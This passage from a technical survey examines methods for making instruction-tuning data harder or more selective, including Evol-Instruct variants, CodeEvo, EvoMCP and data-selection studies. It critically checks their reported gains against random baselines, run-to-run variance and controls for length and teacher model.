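Programming is a better test of the method because a computer can check the results. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, adapted Evol-Instruct to code. They dropped the prompt for rarer instructions and added two new ones, one for supplying faulty code as a misleading reference and one for requiring a more efficient program. They started with 20,000 pairs from the Code Alpaca dataset and collected about 78,000 over three rounds, using gpt-3.5-turbo to write both the instructions and the answers. They used a separate development set to decide when to stop.

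The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval and on MBPP, a test of 500 short Python problems.

| Base model | HumanEval before | HumanEval after | MBPP before | MBPP after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder 15B | 33.6 | 57.3 | 43.6 | 51.8 |
| CodeLlama-Python 34B | 53.7 | 71.5 | 56.2 | 61.2 |

These are large gains on tests that no judge model can distort. But the base models had no instruction tuning, and tuning on ordinary coding pairs would have raised their scores too. Luo and colleagues checked this by tuning StarCoder on the seeds alone, and then on each round's output alone, with 19,000 to 20,000 pairs every time:

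| Training data | HumanEval |
| --- | --- |
| Seeds | 45.7 |
| Round 1 | 56.1 |
| Round 2 | 53.0 |
| Round 3 | 54.3 |
| Round 4 | 51.2 |

One round of rewriting the instructions raised the number of solved problems by 17 out of 164. The seed instructions also produced the lowest score when Luo and colleagues matched the amount of text instead of the number of pairs, so the quantity of data doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that the main cause was the greater complexity of the instructions.

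The later rounds don't fit this explanation well. Their instructions should have been harder still, yet none of these rounds beat round 1. We would also expect a jump followed by a plateau if the improvement came mostly from the answers. Unless Luo and colleagues also gave the seed instructions new answers, the first round changed both the instructions and who wrote the answers. Combining the rounds worked best, which suggests that variety helped too.

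The published examples also raise doubts about how much harder the problems became. One seed is a request for a database query that finds all items in the category "clothes". By the third round, the query must also exclude a brand, stay within a price range, accept only two colours, sort by date and return the first ten results. The task is longer, but a programmer who can write the first two conditions can probably write the others. In another example, a request for a Java class that stores students and their courses became one for a library system that calculates the average reading time for each book. This looks like a change of subject, though none of the prompts included an instruction to change it.

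### Whether evolved instructions are really harder

Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the difficulty of their instructions, and the ratings rose with every round. But ChatGPT had also written the instructions and had been prompted to make them harder, so an independent check would be better.

In *CodeEvo*, Sun, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked five people with programming experience to rate the difficulty of three versions of each problem from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult): the seed, a version from Evol-Instruct, and a version from their own method, CodeEvo. CodeEvo's problems had the highest average rating, about 3.5. The Evol-Instruct versions came second but were not consistently rated harder than the seeds.

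This is a small study by the developers of a competing method. The raters gave their impressions without solving the problems, and their instructions mentioned that some came from "a new framework", which may have influenced them. Still, the result for Evol-Instruct fits examples like the clothes query.

To avoid this kind of padding, CodeEvo has a language model plan each new problem before writing it. The model chooses the programming concepts to combine, describes how they depend on each other and sets a target difficulty. Some new problems still contain arbitrary requirements. In one seed problem, the task is to check whether a string is the abbreviation of a past programming contest, and a rewritten version requires the program to print "Special Case" if the contest number is a multiple of 7.

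Sun and colleagues also tested Evol-Instruct on a recent model, Qwen3-8B, which could already solve 82.9 percent of HumanEval. They used different teachers to generate two sets of 25,000 pairs from the same seeds. Training on the set from two 32-billion-parameter models lowered Qwen3-8B's score on all nine coding measures, with HumanEval falling to 79.2. Training on the set from the larger gpt-oss-120B raised all nine, though HumanEval only reached 84.5. These are single runs, so small differences could be noise. But the 1.6-point gain is much smaller than the gains in 2023, when the base models started much lower, and the drop with weaker teachers shows that Evol-Instruct can make a model worse.

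### Letting a model write the rewriting rules

Each new subject needs its own rewriting prompts, because a demand for lower memory use makes sense for a programming task but not for a travel question. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model design the prompts.

Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, starts with a general prompt. It tells the model to list ways of making the instruction more complex, make a plan, carry it out in 10 to 20 extra words, and then fix anything unreasonable. The model rewrites a small batch of instructions several times with this prompt. A second model, the optimizer, reads the results, describes what went wrong and revises the prompt. The optimizer does this several times in parallel, and the candidate prompt with the lowest failure rate goes on to the next step:

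failure rate = failed rewrites / instructions in a development set

Software detects failures from the way a model answers the rewritten instruction. For example, an answer that begins with "Thank you" and ends in a question mark suggests that the rewrite was no longer a task, and one containing "please provide" suggests that the rewrite had lost necessary information. These rules take little compute, but like the original four, they don't test correctness. Zeng and colleagues examined 200 maths problems rewritten with the starting prompt and found that common faults included irrelevant details, contradictions and unrealistic calculations.

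They compared the seeds, ordinary Evol-Instruct and their own method, using GPT-4 to rewrite the instructions in both cases. These are the results for the smaller base models, Mistral-7B for the first three tests and CodeLlama-13B-Python for HumanEval:

| Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds | 6.88 | 84.1 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| Evol-Instruct | 6.80 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
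| Auto Evol-Instruct | 7.51 | 84.4 | 70.7 | 65.9 |

The order is clear on the two tests with known answers, but the better method differs between the two judge-scored tests. Ordinary Evol-Instruct scored slightly below the seeds on MT-Bench, although the drop is too small to mean much. With larger base models, Auto Evol-Instruct came first on all four tests.

Zeng and colleagues also measured complexity by counting the skills and topics that an automatic tagger assigned to each instruction. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the maths problems using Evol-Instruct, the average rose only from 4.82 tags to 4.90, yet the GSM8K score rose from 56.9 to 61.4. It's hard to believe that 0.08 extra tags per problem caused this. Either the tags don't capture the kind of complexity that matters, or much of the gain came from elsewhere. The answers are a plausible source, since people wrote the original GSM8K solutions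 and a language model may explain its steps differently.

Optimizing the prompt raised GSM8K scores at first, but they fell quickly after 12 rounds of revision. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the prompt had filled up with unnecessary instructions. A builder therefore shouldn't rely on the failure rate alone to decide when to stop, and should also occasionally tune a model and test it on held-out problems.

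### One step in a larger pipeline

By 2025, Evol-Instruct was a standard part of larger systems. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* to build Infinity Instruct Subject, a set of about 1.5 million instructions from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They began with 7 million public examples and kept 1.2 million that covered rare topics, needed several skills or had a high loss under a base model. A language model then rewrote these with four of the Evol-Instruct operations, and another check removed poor results. Finally, a strong model compared a tuned model's answers with reference answers, listed the tuned model's weaknesses and wrote new questions to target them.

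Llama-3-8B tuned on this set scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.3 on Arena-Hard, against 22.9 and 20.6 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Du and colleagues report no tests with known answers. Tuning on an older Evol-Instruct set of 143,000 examples gave scores of only 8.5 and 5.1. ShareGPT data gave slightly higher scores, 9.7 and 6.5, which reverses the order that Xu and colleagues found. The new set differs from the older Evol-Instruct set in its size, its seeds and probably its teacher, so the large gap in scores isn't evidence that any single step of the pipeline caused it.

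In a smaller but more useful experiment, Du and colleagues made subsets of exactly 20,000 examples that varied in depth and coverage. They calculated depth from the number of skill tags and the base model's loss, and coverage from how much of a two-dimensional map of meanings the instructions occupied. Scores rose with both, but coverage seemed to matter more at this size. If that holds elsewhere, the one Evol-Instruct prompt in six that asks for something rarer may be more useful than its share suggests, at least for datasets of tens of thousands of examples.

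### Evolving tasks for agents

An agent is a model that works on a task using tools such as databases, online forms or file storage. If an agent's task is rewritten to make it harder, the data it needs must exist, and the program that checks the result must match the new request.

*EvoMCP* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. In each round, the student model attempts a set of tasks. A planner uses its failures to pick something to practise, and a second component changes an existing task to require it. In one original task, the agent gets records of five training runs and must find the run with the shortest responses at the end. In the harder version, it must find the run with the shortest responses at each of six checkpoints, and the checking program rejects the old answer that names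 a single run. A teacher model, Qwen3.8-Max, then demonstrates the changed task, and the student trains only on demonstrations that pass the check.

This makes it possible to measure difficulty by whether models solve the tasks, instead of asking for ratings. The evolved tasks were harder for the student, Qwen3.6-27B, which failed 45.3 percent of them, compared with 24.5 percent of the original tasks. The teacher's success rate fell less, from 89.7 to 78.9 percent, so it could still solve most of the evolved tasks.

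Gao and colleagues ran three rounds with 2,400 demonstrations in each. They compared the result with "static" training, which repeats the original demonstrations for the same number of steps. Toolathlon, MCPMark and MCP-Atlas are tests of tool use, and the scores are percentages of tasks passed:

| Model | Toolathlon | MCPMark | MCP-Atlas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 36.9 | 56.7 | 61.0 |
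| Static, round 1 | 40.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| EvoMCP without student feedback, round 1 | 42.2 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| EvoMCP without harder tasks, round 1 | 42.4 | 57.4 | 66.2 |
| EvoMCP without improved demonstrations, round 1 | 44.3 | 59.5 | 67.8 |
| EvoMCP, round 1 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 68.4 |
| Static, round 3 | 39.8 | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| EvoMCP, round 3 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 73.6 |

Changing the tasks clearly contributed in the first round, since leaving them unchanged lowered scores by 2.2 to 4.2 points. The wider gap in round 3 is harder to interpret because by then the static model had been trained repeatedly on the same demonstrations, while the other was trained on new ones each time. A comparison with a model trained on new tasks of the original difficulty would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty and how much from novelty.

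The student feedback is a bigger problem because it came from the student's attempts at the same three benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used for the final scores. Without this feedback, EvoMCP's first-round lead over static training shrinks by about three quarters on every test, for example from 5.8 points to 1.4 on Toolathlon. The feedback could have helped by targeting the model's real weaknesses or by tailoring the data to the tests.

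### Rewriting the answers

A dataset builder can also keep the instruction and improve only the answer. A teacher model can correct the answer, expand it or change its style, and one rewriting prompt often does all of these together. Suppose a dataset contains Alpaca's mistake about Tanzania:

| Version | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Before | The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam. |
| Corrected | The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma. |
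| Corrected and expanded | The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma. Dar es Salaam, the largest city, was the capital before the government decided to move in the 1970s. |
| Corrected, expanded and restyled | Great question! Tanzania's capital is **Dodoma**. Many people expect it to be **Dar es Salaam**, the country's largest city, which was the capital until the government decided to move in the 1970s. |

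The correction changes only one fact. The expansion adds true information but also trains the model to write more than the user asked for. The restyled version adds no facts about Tanzania's capitals, but a judge that favors friendly, formatted answers might prefer it. A builder who compares only the first and last versions can't tell which change led to a higher score. Training a separate model on each version would show this, and the most important version to include is the one with corrections alone.

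Correcting an answer requires finding its errors, which is easier for code because software can run it. In CodeEvo, one model writes a program and tests for it, and a computer runs both. A second model reads the problem, the program and the output, then explains what is wrong, and the first model tries again up to three times. If the program still fails, the system tries an easier version of the problem. CodeEvo uses the second model because the first model's tests can be wrong or incomplete, so a faulty program may pass them.

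Only a small fraction of the new pairs passed the filter when the 32-billion-parameter models were the teachers, and the share fell with each round as the problems became harder. This is a drawback of checking answers, since a teacher's correct answers are concentrated on the problems that are easy for it.

Sun and colleagues compared CodeEvo data with Evol-Instruct data from the same seeds and teachers. With the 32-billion-parameter teachers, 17,000 CodeEvo pairs gave Qwen3-8B higher scores than 25,000 Evol-Instruct pairs on all nine measures. With gpt-oss-120B as the teacher, CodeEvo gave higher scores on seven of the nine, mostly by smaller margins. We would expect this if checking answers matters more when the teacher makes more mistakes. But CodeEvo also writes its instructions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

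EvoMCP comes closer to isolating it. If the teacher fails a task, a model diagnoses the failure and writes a short general procedure for avoiding it, and the teacher tries again. If the teacher succeeds but makes errors or unnecessary tool calls, it repeats the task with notes on what to improve. The advice and notes are then removed, so the student sees only the better demonstration. Among demonstrations that had already passed the check, repeating the task reduced the average number of tool errors from 2.6 to 1.6 and the length by 9 percent. These answers became better and shorter, unlike the expanded answer about Tanzania.

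The table of EvoMCP results shows that the student's first-round scores were 0.6 to 2.3 points lower without this step. Every version used the same number of demonstrations, all of which had passed the check. But the step also lets the teacher complete tasks it would otherwise have failed, so it changes which tasks the student practises as well as how well the teacher performs them. Cleaner demonstrations may therefore account for only part of the gain.

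Even good answers from a strong model can make a student model worse, as happened with Olmo 3 Think. Dataset builders who rewrite answers should therefore test them on the student, because a high rating from a teacher or judge model doesn't show that the student will improve.

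## Checking the gain against a random sample

A selected subset differs from the full dataset in both size and content, and either difference can change a benchmark score. With the same number of passes over the data, a model tuned on a tenth of the examples takes a tenth of the training steps, so it stays closer to the base model and learns fewer of the full dataset's errors. A random sample of the same size has the same advantage. If a model tuned on it scores as well as one tuned on the selected subset, the selection method contributed nothing beyond reducing the dataset's size.

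Researchers need to draw several random samples and train a model on each, because random samples differ and two training runs on the same sample also give different models. The spread of the results shows how much scores vary when the data isn't deliberately selected. The same control works for rewritten data, where the comparison set is a random sample of the original pairs.

### Five draws from a million examples

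Many selection methods first succeeded on small pools from a single source, such as Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) retested six methods on OpenHermes 2.5, a mixture of about a million examples from 16 sources. Each method chose 10,000 examples, and Xia and colleagues also drew five random samples of the same size. They left out methods that need a strong outside model to grade examples, such as AlpaGasus and DEITA, because grading a million costs too much.

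The table gives average scores for Llama 3 8B on BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval. The average includes IFEval twice, once with strict scoring and once with loose scoring.

| Training data | How it chooses | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, five draws | By chance | 51.64, 52.77, 53.69, 54.01, 52.89 |
| DiverseEvol | Far from the examples already chosen | 53.45 |
| ZIP | Little repetition, measured by how badly the text compresses | 52.89 |
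| SelectIT | The model's own ratings, adjusted for uncertainty | 51.79 |
| LESS | Effect on a small target set, estimated from gradients | 50.79 |
| IFD | Instruction helps little in predicting the answer | 48.69 |
| Cross-entropy | Highest loss | 47.59 |
| All data | No selection | 57.17 |

The random scores have a mean of 53.00 and a range of 2.37 points. Their standard deviation is

s = √[((51.64 − 53.00)² + … + (52.89 − 53.00)²) / 4] = 0.92

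Each selection method has only one run here. If its scores vary between runs as much as the random ones do, its distance from the random mean must exceed

2.78 × 0.92 × √(1 + 1/5) = 2.8 points

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 2.78 is the standard 5 percent cut-off for a spread estimated from five values, and the square root allows for error in both the single run and the random mean. A method would therefore need about 55.8, and none of the six comes close. DiverseEvol leads by 0.45. IFD is 4.3 points below the mean, so on this pool it was probably worse than choosing at random.

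With only one random draw, the conclusion would have depended on which draw was used. DiverseEvol scores 1.8 points above the first draw, a gain many papers would report as a success, but 0.6 points below the fourth.

Xia and colleagues also ran a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks two groups of scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Across two base models and two pools, the p-values ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, so no method was significantly better than random. But the test had very little power, because it ranked scores from different benchmarks together, and scores vary far more between benchmarks than between methods. For example, the models tuned on random samples averaged 63 on MMLU and 43 on strict IFEval. Applied to the published scores, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.1 even for the model tuned on all the data, which beat the best random draw by more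 than 3 points. The high p-values are therefore weak evidence that the methods are no better than random. Comparing the methods with the spread of the five random draws is more informative, although it would also miss a gain of one or two points.

For Llama, 10,000 random examples didn't replace the full million, despite the paper's subtitle, "Random Selection Is Almost All You Need". Llama scored 4.2 points higher overall with the full data than it averaged with the random samples. Nearly two thirds of that lead came from GSM8K, where it scored 73.2 with the full data and averaged 57.2 with the random samples. Qwen2 7B was already good at these problems before tuning. It did better on GSM8K with the random samples than with the full data, and its overall gain from using the full data was only 1.6 points.

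### How much scores vary between runs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained it three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. The scores on a Greek benchmark were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

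They estimate the number of runs needed for each dataset as

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gain to be detected. The two constants give a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 90 percent chance of detecting a real gain. With their σ of 4.4, confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per dataset. With the 0.92 from the OpenHermes experiment, a gain of two points would take 5 runs per dataset, and a gain of one point would take 18. Few papers on data selection train that many models.

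Kirouane and Petrocheilos also compared 15,607 examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning with 15,607 random ones. Training on the selected examples gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random ones and 69.5 for the whole pool of 62,562. Their heading for this result is "Data selection does nothing", which is too strong because noise could have hidden a real gain. They had predicted a gain of more than two points, and by their own formula, reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about 100 runs of each.

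Seeds also matter in ordinary fine-tuning on classification and reading tasks. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 over five seeds, which is a standard deviation of 3.6 points. No seed, including the popular 42, was consistently better than the others, so agreeing on one good seed wouldn't solve the problem.

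### Coverage and length

A method designed to find good examples can do worse than chance if its score favours one kind of example, because the resulting dataset is narrow, while a random sample roughly keeps the pool's mix of topics and formats. Xia and colleagues noticed that the instructions IFD chose from OpenHermes were very short, averaging 42 tokens.

To test this explanation, Xia and colleagues sorted the pool into clusters of similar examples and took the highest-scoring ones from every cluster. With Llama, the cross-entropy method's result rose from 47.6 to 52.5 and IFD's from 48.7 to 51.1, while LESS gained half a point and SelectIT lost a little. They conclude that diversity matters more than quality. But none of the four methods reached the mean for random samples, with either Llama or Qwen. Clustering seems to have recovered much of the performance lost by selecting on scores,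 but these results don't show that a quality score is useful once coverage is good.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) measure coverage directly in *Rethinking Data Selection* by clustering the pool and comparing each cluster's share of the pool with its share of the subset. If half the pool is maths and half is cooking, a subset that is 90 percent maths has poor coverage. They measure the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are the same and grows as they differ more.

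Pandia and colleagues tested five difficulty scores on three multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Random samples always had the best coverage and often gave the best accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and a subset's mismatch with the pool ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. Subset size must account for part of this correlation, because the calculation combines subsets containing 1 to 75 percent of the data, and a larger subset both matches the pool better and gives the model more to learn from. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for coverage than it looks. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether better coverage causes higher accuracy.

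Their selection experiment is a more direct test. They made as many clusters as they wanted examples and took one example at random from each. On the multiple-choice datasets, this was about as good as ordinary random sampling. They then tried it with OLMo 2 on 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data, which cover many subjects:

| Share of data | MMLU, random | MMLU, coverage | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, coverage |
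| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 60.9 | 61.6 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 61.2 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 61.6 | 62.7 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| 15% | 61.9 | 62.1 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 25% | 61.7 | 62.6 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| All | 62.2 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Selecting for coverage scores higher than random sampling on MMLU at every sample size, though never by much. On HumanEval, a 3-point lead could be noise, because the random sample's score drops by more than 5 points when the sample grows from 5 to 10 percent and then recovers. Deliberate coverage would plausibly help more with a mixed pool, since a small random sample can easily miss a rare subject. Taking the hardest example from each cluster instead of a random one gave no improvement in the multiple-choice experiments.

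Length was the only selection criterion that clearly worked for Xia and colleagues, and only with one of their models, Llama. They again took 10,000 examples, selecting by token length within each cluster. With OpenHermes, Llama scored 56.23, which is 3.2 points above the random mean and above the 2.8-point threshold. With WildChat, it scored 55.51, compared with a random mean of 53.35 and 54.58 for all the data. Qwen2 didn't benefit, scoring 0.1 points above the random mean with OpenHermes and 0.6 below with WildChat. Longer examples contain more text, so a random sample with the same number of examples isn't a complete control.

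### Selecting for known tasks

Selection methods beat random selection most clearly when they use information about the tasks the model will face. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tülu 2, an earlier version of the Tülu 3 recipe, and drew a smaller pool of 200,000 from them. They compared nine approaches, including two random baselines. One sampled from the whole pool, so large sources dominated, while the balanced baseline sampled as equally as possible from every source.

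Each approach selected 10,000 examples for tuning Llama 2 7B. The averages cover seven tests, and methods that target a task made a separate selection for each one:

| Method | AlpacaEval, 200,000 pool | Average, 200,000 pool | AlpacaEval, 5.8 million pool | Average, 5.8 million pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, unbalanced | 18.4 | 40.9 | 15.1 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced | 33.2 | 42.2 | 29.0 | 41.1 |
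| IFD | 45.9 | 38.7 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| RDS+ | 42.3 | 46.4 | 53.5 | 50.5 |

With the small pool, IFD more than doubled the AlpacaEval score of unbalanced random selection, yet its seven-task average was 2.2 points lower. On AlpacaEval alone, IFD would have looked like a large improvement. Ivison and colleagues link this result to the amount of GPT-written data that IFD selects. IFD's biggest loss was on SQuAD, a reading test, where it scored 57.9 against 83.5 for random selection. SQuAD compares the words of an answer with a short reference, so a correct but wordy reply loses marks. Some of that loss may therefore come from a change in answer format rather than in reading ability.

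RDS+ chooses examples that resemble sample questions from the target task:

1. The base model reads every example in the pool and every sample question with its answer. Software takes the model's internal representation at each token and averages them, giving later tokens more weight because their representations reflect more of the text. For a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.
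2. Software measures the similarity between each sample question and each example in the pool.
3. The first sample question gets its most similar example, then the second gets its own, and so on. The process repeats until the dataset is large enough.

To build one dataset for several tasks, RDS+ likewise selects examples for each task in turn. Training on 326,000 examples selected this way gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection, 44.5 for unbalanced random selection and 50.8 for training on everything. The two random baselines differ by 3 points, so a paper should say which one it used.

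The sample questions come from the same benchmarks as the test questions but don't overlap with them. For GSM8K, they were 8 worked problems, and for AlpacaEval, 50 prompts that Ivison and colleagues removed from the test. Selecting data this way is useful to a builder who knows what the model is for, but it doesn't show that the selected examples are better in general. When Ivison and colleagues used Arena-Hard prompts as the samples instead, the average stayed high at 50.4. But in a second experiment, with the Tülu 3 sources and Llama 3.1 8B, the same substitution lowered the average from 76.1 to 67.3, well below the 74.7 of balanced random selection. The choice of sample questions can therefore matter more than the choice between RDS+ and random selection. The 1.4-point lead of RDS+ in this second experiment is uncertain because the RDS+ results are single runs, while the random results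 are means of three runs with fresh samples.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, repeated this kind of comparison with three training seeds for each method and three random draws. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool of 200,000. Targeted selection usually beat random selection when the subset was small, but the advantage shrank as the subset grew. RDS+ was best on GSM8K at every size, while LESS was best on three of the other four tasks. With a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, RDS+ matched or beat LESS, and no way of picking the nearest examples was consistently best. In some cases, even the strongest methods did not improve on the model before tuning.

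Another targeted method has more thorough repetition behind it. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, start from a symmetry. If training takes a small step of size η on example x, the loss on another example z falls by about

η × ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(x)

where each ∇ℓ is a gradient, the list of rates at which that example's loss changes with the model's weights. Swapping x and z leaves the product unchanged. So instead of training on every candidate and measuring the effect on the target task, they train briefly on 1,024 examples from the target task and measure how much the loss changes on every candidate. Half of the final dataset consists of the candidates with the largest changes, and the other half is random.

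They averaged ten runs of each experiment, drawing new pools, target examples and test sets every time. They kept the number of training steps the same for every subset size and chose the learning rate that worked best for random selection, which put their own method at a slight disadvantage. It still achieved a lower loss than random selection in all five instruction-tuning setups, and in some cases the improvement was as large as that from doubling the number of examples. But the loss measures how well the model predicts the target dataset's answers, which GPT models wrote. A model could lower its loss by matching their phrasing without solving more problems. The random baseline also doesn't use the 1,024 target examples, which a builder who has them could add to the training data.

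### Changing the pool, the size or the test

A method that beats random selection once may not do so again under slightly different conditions. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and longest-answer selection in more than 60 configurations. They used LLaMA 7B, four source datasets and subsets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, with three random draws as the baseline.

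On AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random selection consistently. With the 15,000 pairs written by Databricks employees, IFD was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. Part of this reversal is probably noise. Any two subsets of 10,000 from that pool share at least half their examples, so they can't differ much. Diddee and Ippolito also used only 300 AlpacaEval prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

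The results also depended on the benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU alone but was competitive on an average of several knowledge and reasoning tests. Methods that did well on AlpacaEval did not reliably do well on IFEval, and with larger subsets the two rankings were almost opposite. Training on the full data beat training on any subset on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which answer follows an instruction.

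One of their controls does favour selection. They removed every example that any of the methods had chosen and drew a random sample from the rest. Models tuned on this sample did worse than the other models in most comparisons. So the methods seem to find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample contains enough of them to make the advantage small and unreliable.

### When a small subset beats the full set

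These results seem to conflict with the many papers in which a small subset beats the full dataset. Han and Huang reported this for 10 percent subsets in 2026, and Jiang and colleagues for 1 percent of Alpaca. Much of the conflict disappears when we compare the experimental conditions.

The pools differ in size. The top 10,000 examples are the top 5 percent of a pool of 200,000 but the top 0.17 percent of a pool of 5.8 million. Examples with such extreme scores are more likely to be odd, for instance unusually short or in an unusual format. This could explain why IFD's average fell by 2.9 points when Ivison and colleagues used it to select from the larger pool, even though it contained everything in the smaller one.

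A filter's effect also depends on how many sources the data comes from. The examples in Alpaca all have similar formats, so a filter can remove many weak ones without losing a whole type of task. In a mixture of 16 sources, the same filter may favour examples from two or three of them. A random sample is also easier to beat in some pools than in others. On Alpaca, Jiang and colleagues' random subsets performed worse than the full data.

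Many of the published wins also rely on a judge model, and the split result for IFD shows that such a win can be a poor guide to results on other tests. The comparison with the full data can also be unfair if researchers use the same training settings for both, because settings that suit 5,000 examples may be wrong for 50,000. Diddee and Ippolito acknowledge that they didn't tune their settings for the full datasets.

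Recent work is still weak on repetition. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares its method with random selection and eight other baselines, choosing 10,000 examples from each of three pools. It reports relative gains over the best baseline of about 2 to 3 percent with Llama 3 8B Instruct and 1 to 2 percent with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. On a score of 50, a 2 percent gain is one point, about the standard deviation between random draws in the OpenHermes experiment. On one pool, the method beat the full data by 4.9 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. But both models were already instruction-tuned, so training on a large, noisy pool could undo some of what they had learned, and a smaller dataset would undo less.

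Even a real gain may not justify its cost. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the price of choosing from Alpaca on rented hardware:

| Step | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Training on all 52,000 pairs | $15.60 |
| Grading with AlpaGasus | $12.66 |
| Selecting with DEITA | $33.80 |
| Selecting with IFD | $111.15 |

Random selection takes almost no compute. Xia and colleagues needed five to seven days on eight A100 processors to run DiverseEvol on OpenHermes. They gave up on another method, Nuggets, because it needed more than 2,000 hours on 40 A100s. Most of the difficulty scores that Pandia and colleagues tested require training on the full dataset first, so using them can't save the compute which that training takes.

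Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ becomes a better use of computation than random selection when the selected set has about 326,000 examples or more. By their formula, scoring all 5.8 million examples with RDS+ takes about 190 times as much computation as training on 10,000 of them, but only six times as much as training on 326,000. For a smaller dataset, a builder could use the scoring computation to train on more random examples or to repeat runs.

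## Checking for length, token count and teacher

Beating a random sample shows that a change to the data helped, but not which part of the change did. Harder instructions, for example, usually come with longer answers, so the model also trains on more text. A stronger teacher may also have written those answers. Any of these other changes could raise the score even if the difficulty made no difference.

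Four training sets with the same number of pairs would separate most of these effects:

| Instructions | Answers | What the change from the row above tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original teacher | |
| Original | New teacher | Teacher |
| Original | New teacher, told to write at the length the harder instructions need | Length and token count |
| Harder | New teacher | Difficulty |

Longer answers add tokens when the number of pairs is fixed. The builder can separate length from token count by adding a fifth set, with short answers but enough extra pairs to match the token total of the longer answers.

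### Matching the number of tokens

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran a comparison of this last kind in *Tree-Instruct*. They took 1,000 random pairs from Alpaca-GPT-4 and prompted GPT-4 to rewrite the instructions in three steps. GPT-4 first broke each instruction's meaning into a tree, then added 3, 6 or 10 nouns or verbs, and finally turned the tree back into a sentence. With ten additions, an instruction about reducing air pollution also mentioned altitudes, factories, vehicles, monitoring equipment and regulations. The tree was meant to keep the rewritten instructions on their original topic, because Evol-Instruct's prompts tend to drift.

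GPT-4 also answered the new instructions. Zhao, Yu and colleagues tuned LLaMA 2 on each set, and GPT-4 compared the answers with text-davinci-003's on AlpacaEval:

| Training data | Total tokens | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 original pairs | 186,464 | 46.0 |
| 4,000 original pairs | 757,042 | 55.9 |
| 1,000 pairs, 3 nodes added | 385,760 | 59.5 |
| 1,000 pairs, deepened with an Evol-Instruct prompt | 556,981 | 64.2 |
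| 1,000 pairs, 6 nodes added | 546,731 | 66.4 |
| 1,000 pairs, 10 nodes added | 608,556 | 72.7 |

Adding nodes produced gains of about 13, 20 and 26 percentage points, but it also lengthened the average pair from 186 to 607 tokens, counting both the instruction and the answer. The 4,000 original pairs control for this growth. They contain 24 percent more tokens than the ten-node set, but the model tuned on them scored 16.8 points lower.

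This control matches the size of the training files but not the amount of text the models processed. Both models trained for the same number of steps. Examples averaged 189 tokens for the model tuned on simple pairs and 609 for the other, so if each step used the same number of examples, the first model processed less than a third as much text. The token totals also include instruction tokens, which usually don't count towards the loss.

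The control doesn't account for answer length either. Training on four thousand short answers still teaches a model to write short answers, and the judge that determines the win rate may prefer long ones. Among the sets with 1,000 pairs, the win rate rises almost in step with the tokens per pair. The Evol-Instruct set and the six-node set are about equally long, and they score within 2.2 points of each other even though their methods differ. A set with simple instructions and long answers would have helped, but Zhao, Yu and colleagues did not train on one.

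Another of their experiments suggests that what the model trains on last matters a great deal. They trained on the 3-, 6- and 10-node sets in different orders. Mixing them gave a win rate of 62.6 percent, starting with the hardest gave 65.1, and ending with the hardest gave 71.0. The data was the same each time, so order alone made a difference of 8.4 points. Perhaps the model's answers most resembled the last set it trained on, which in the best run had the longest examples.

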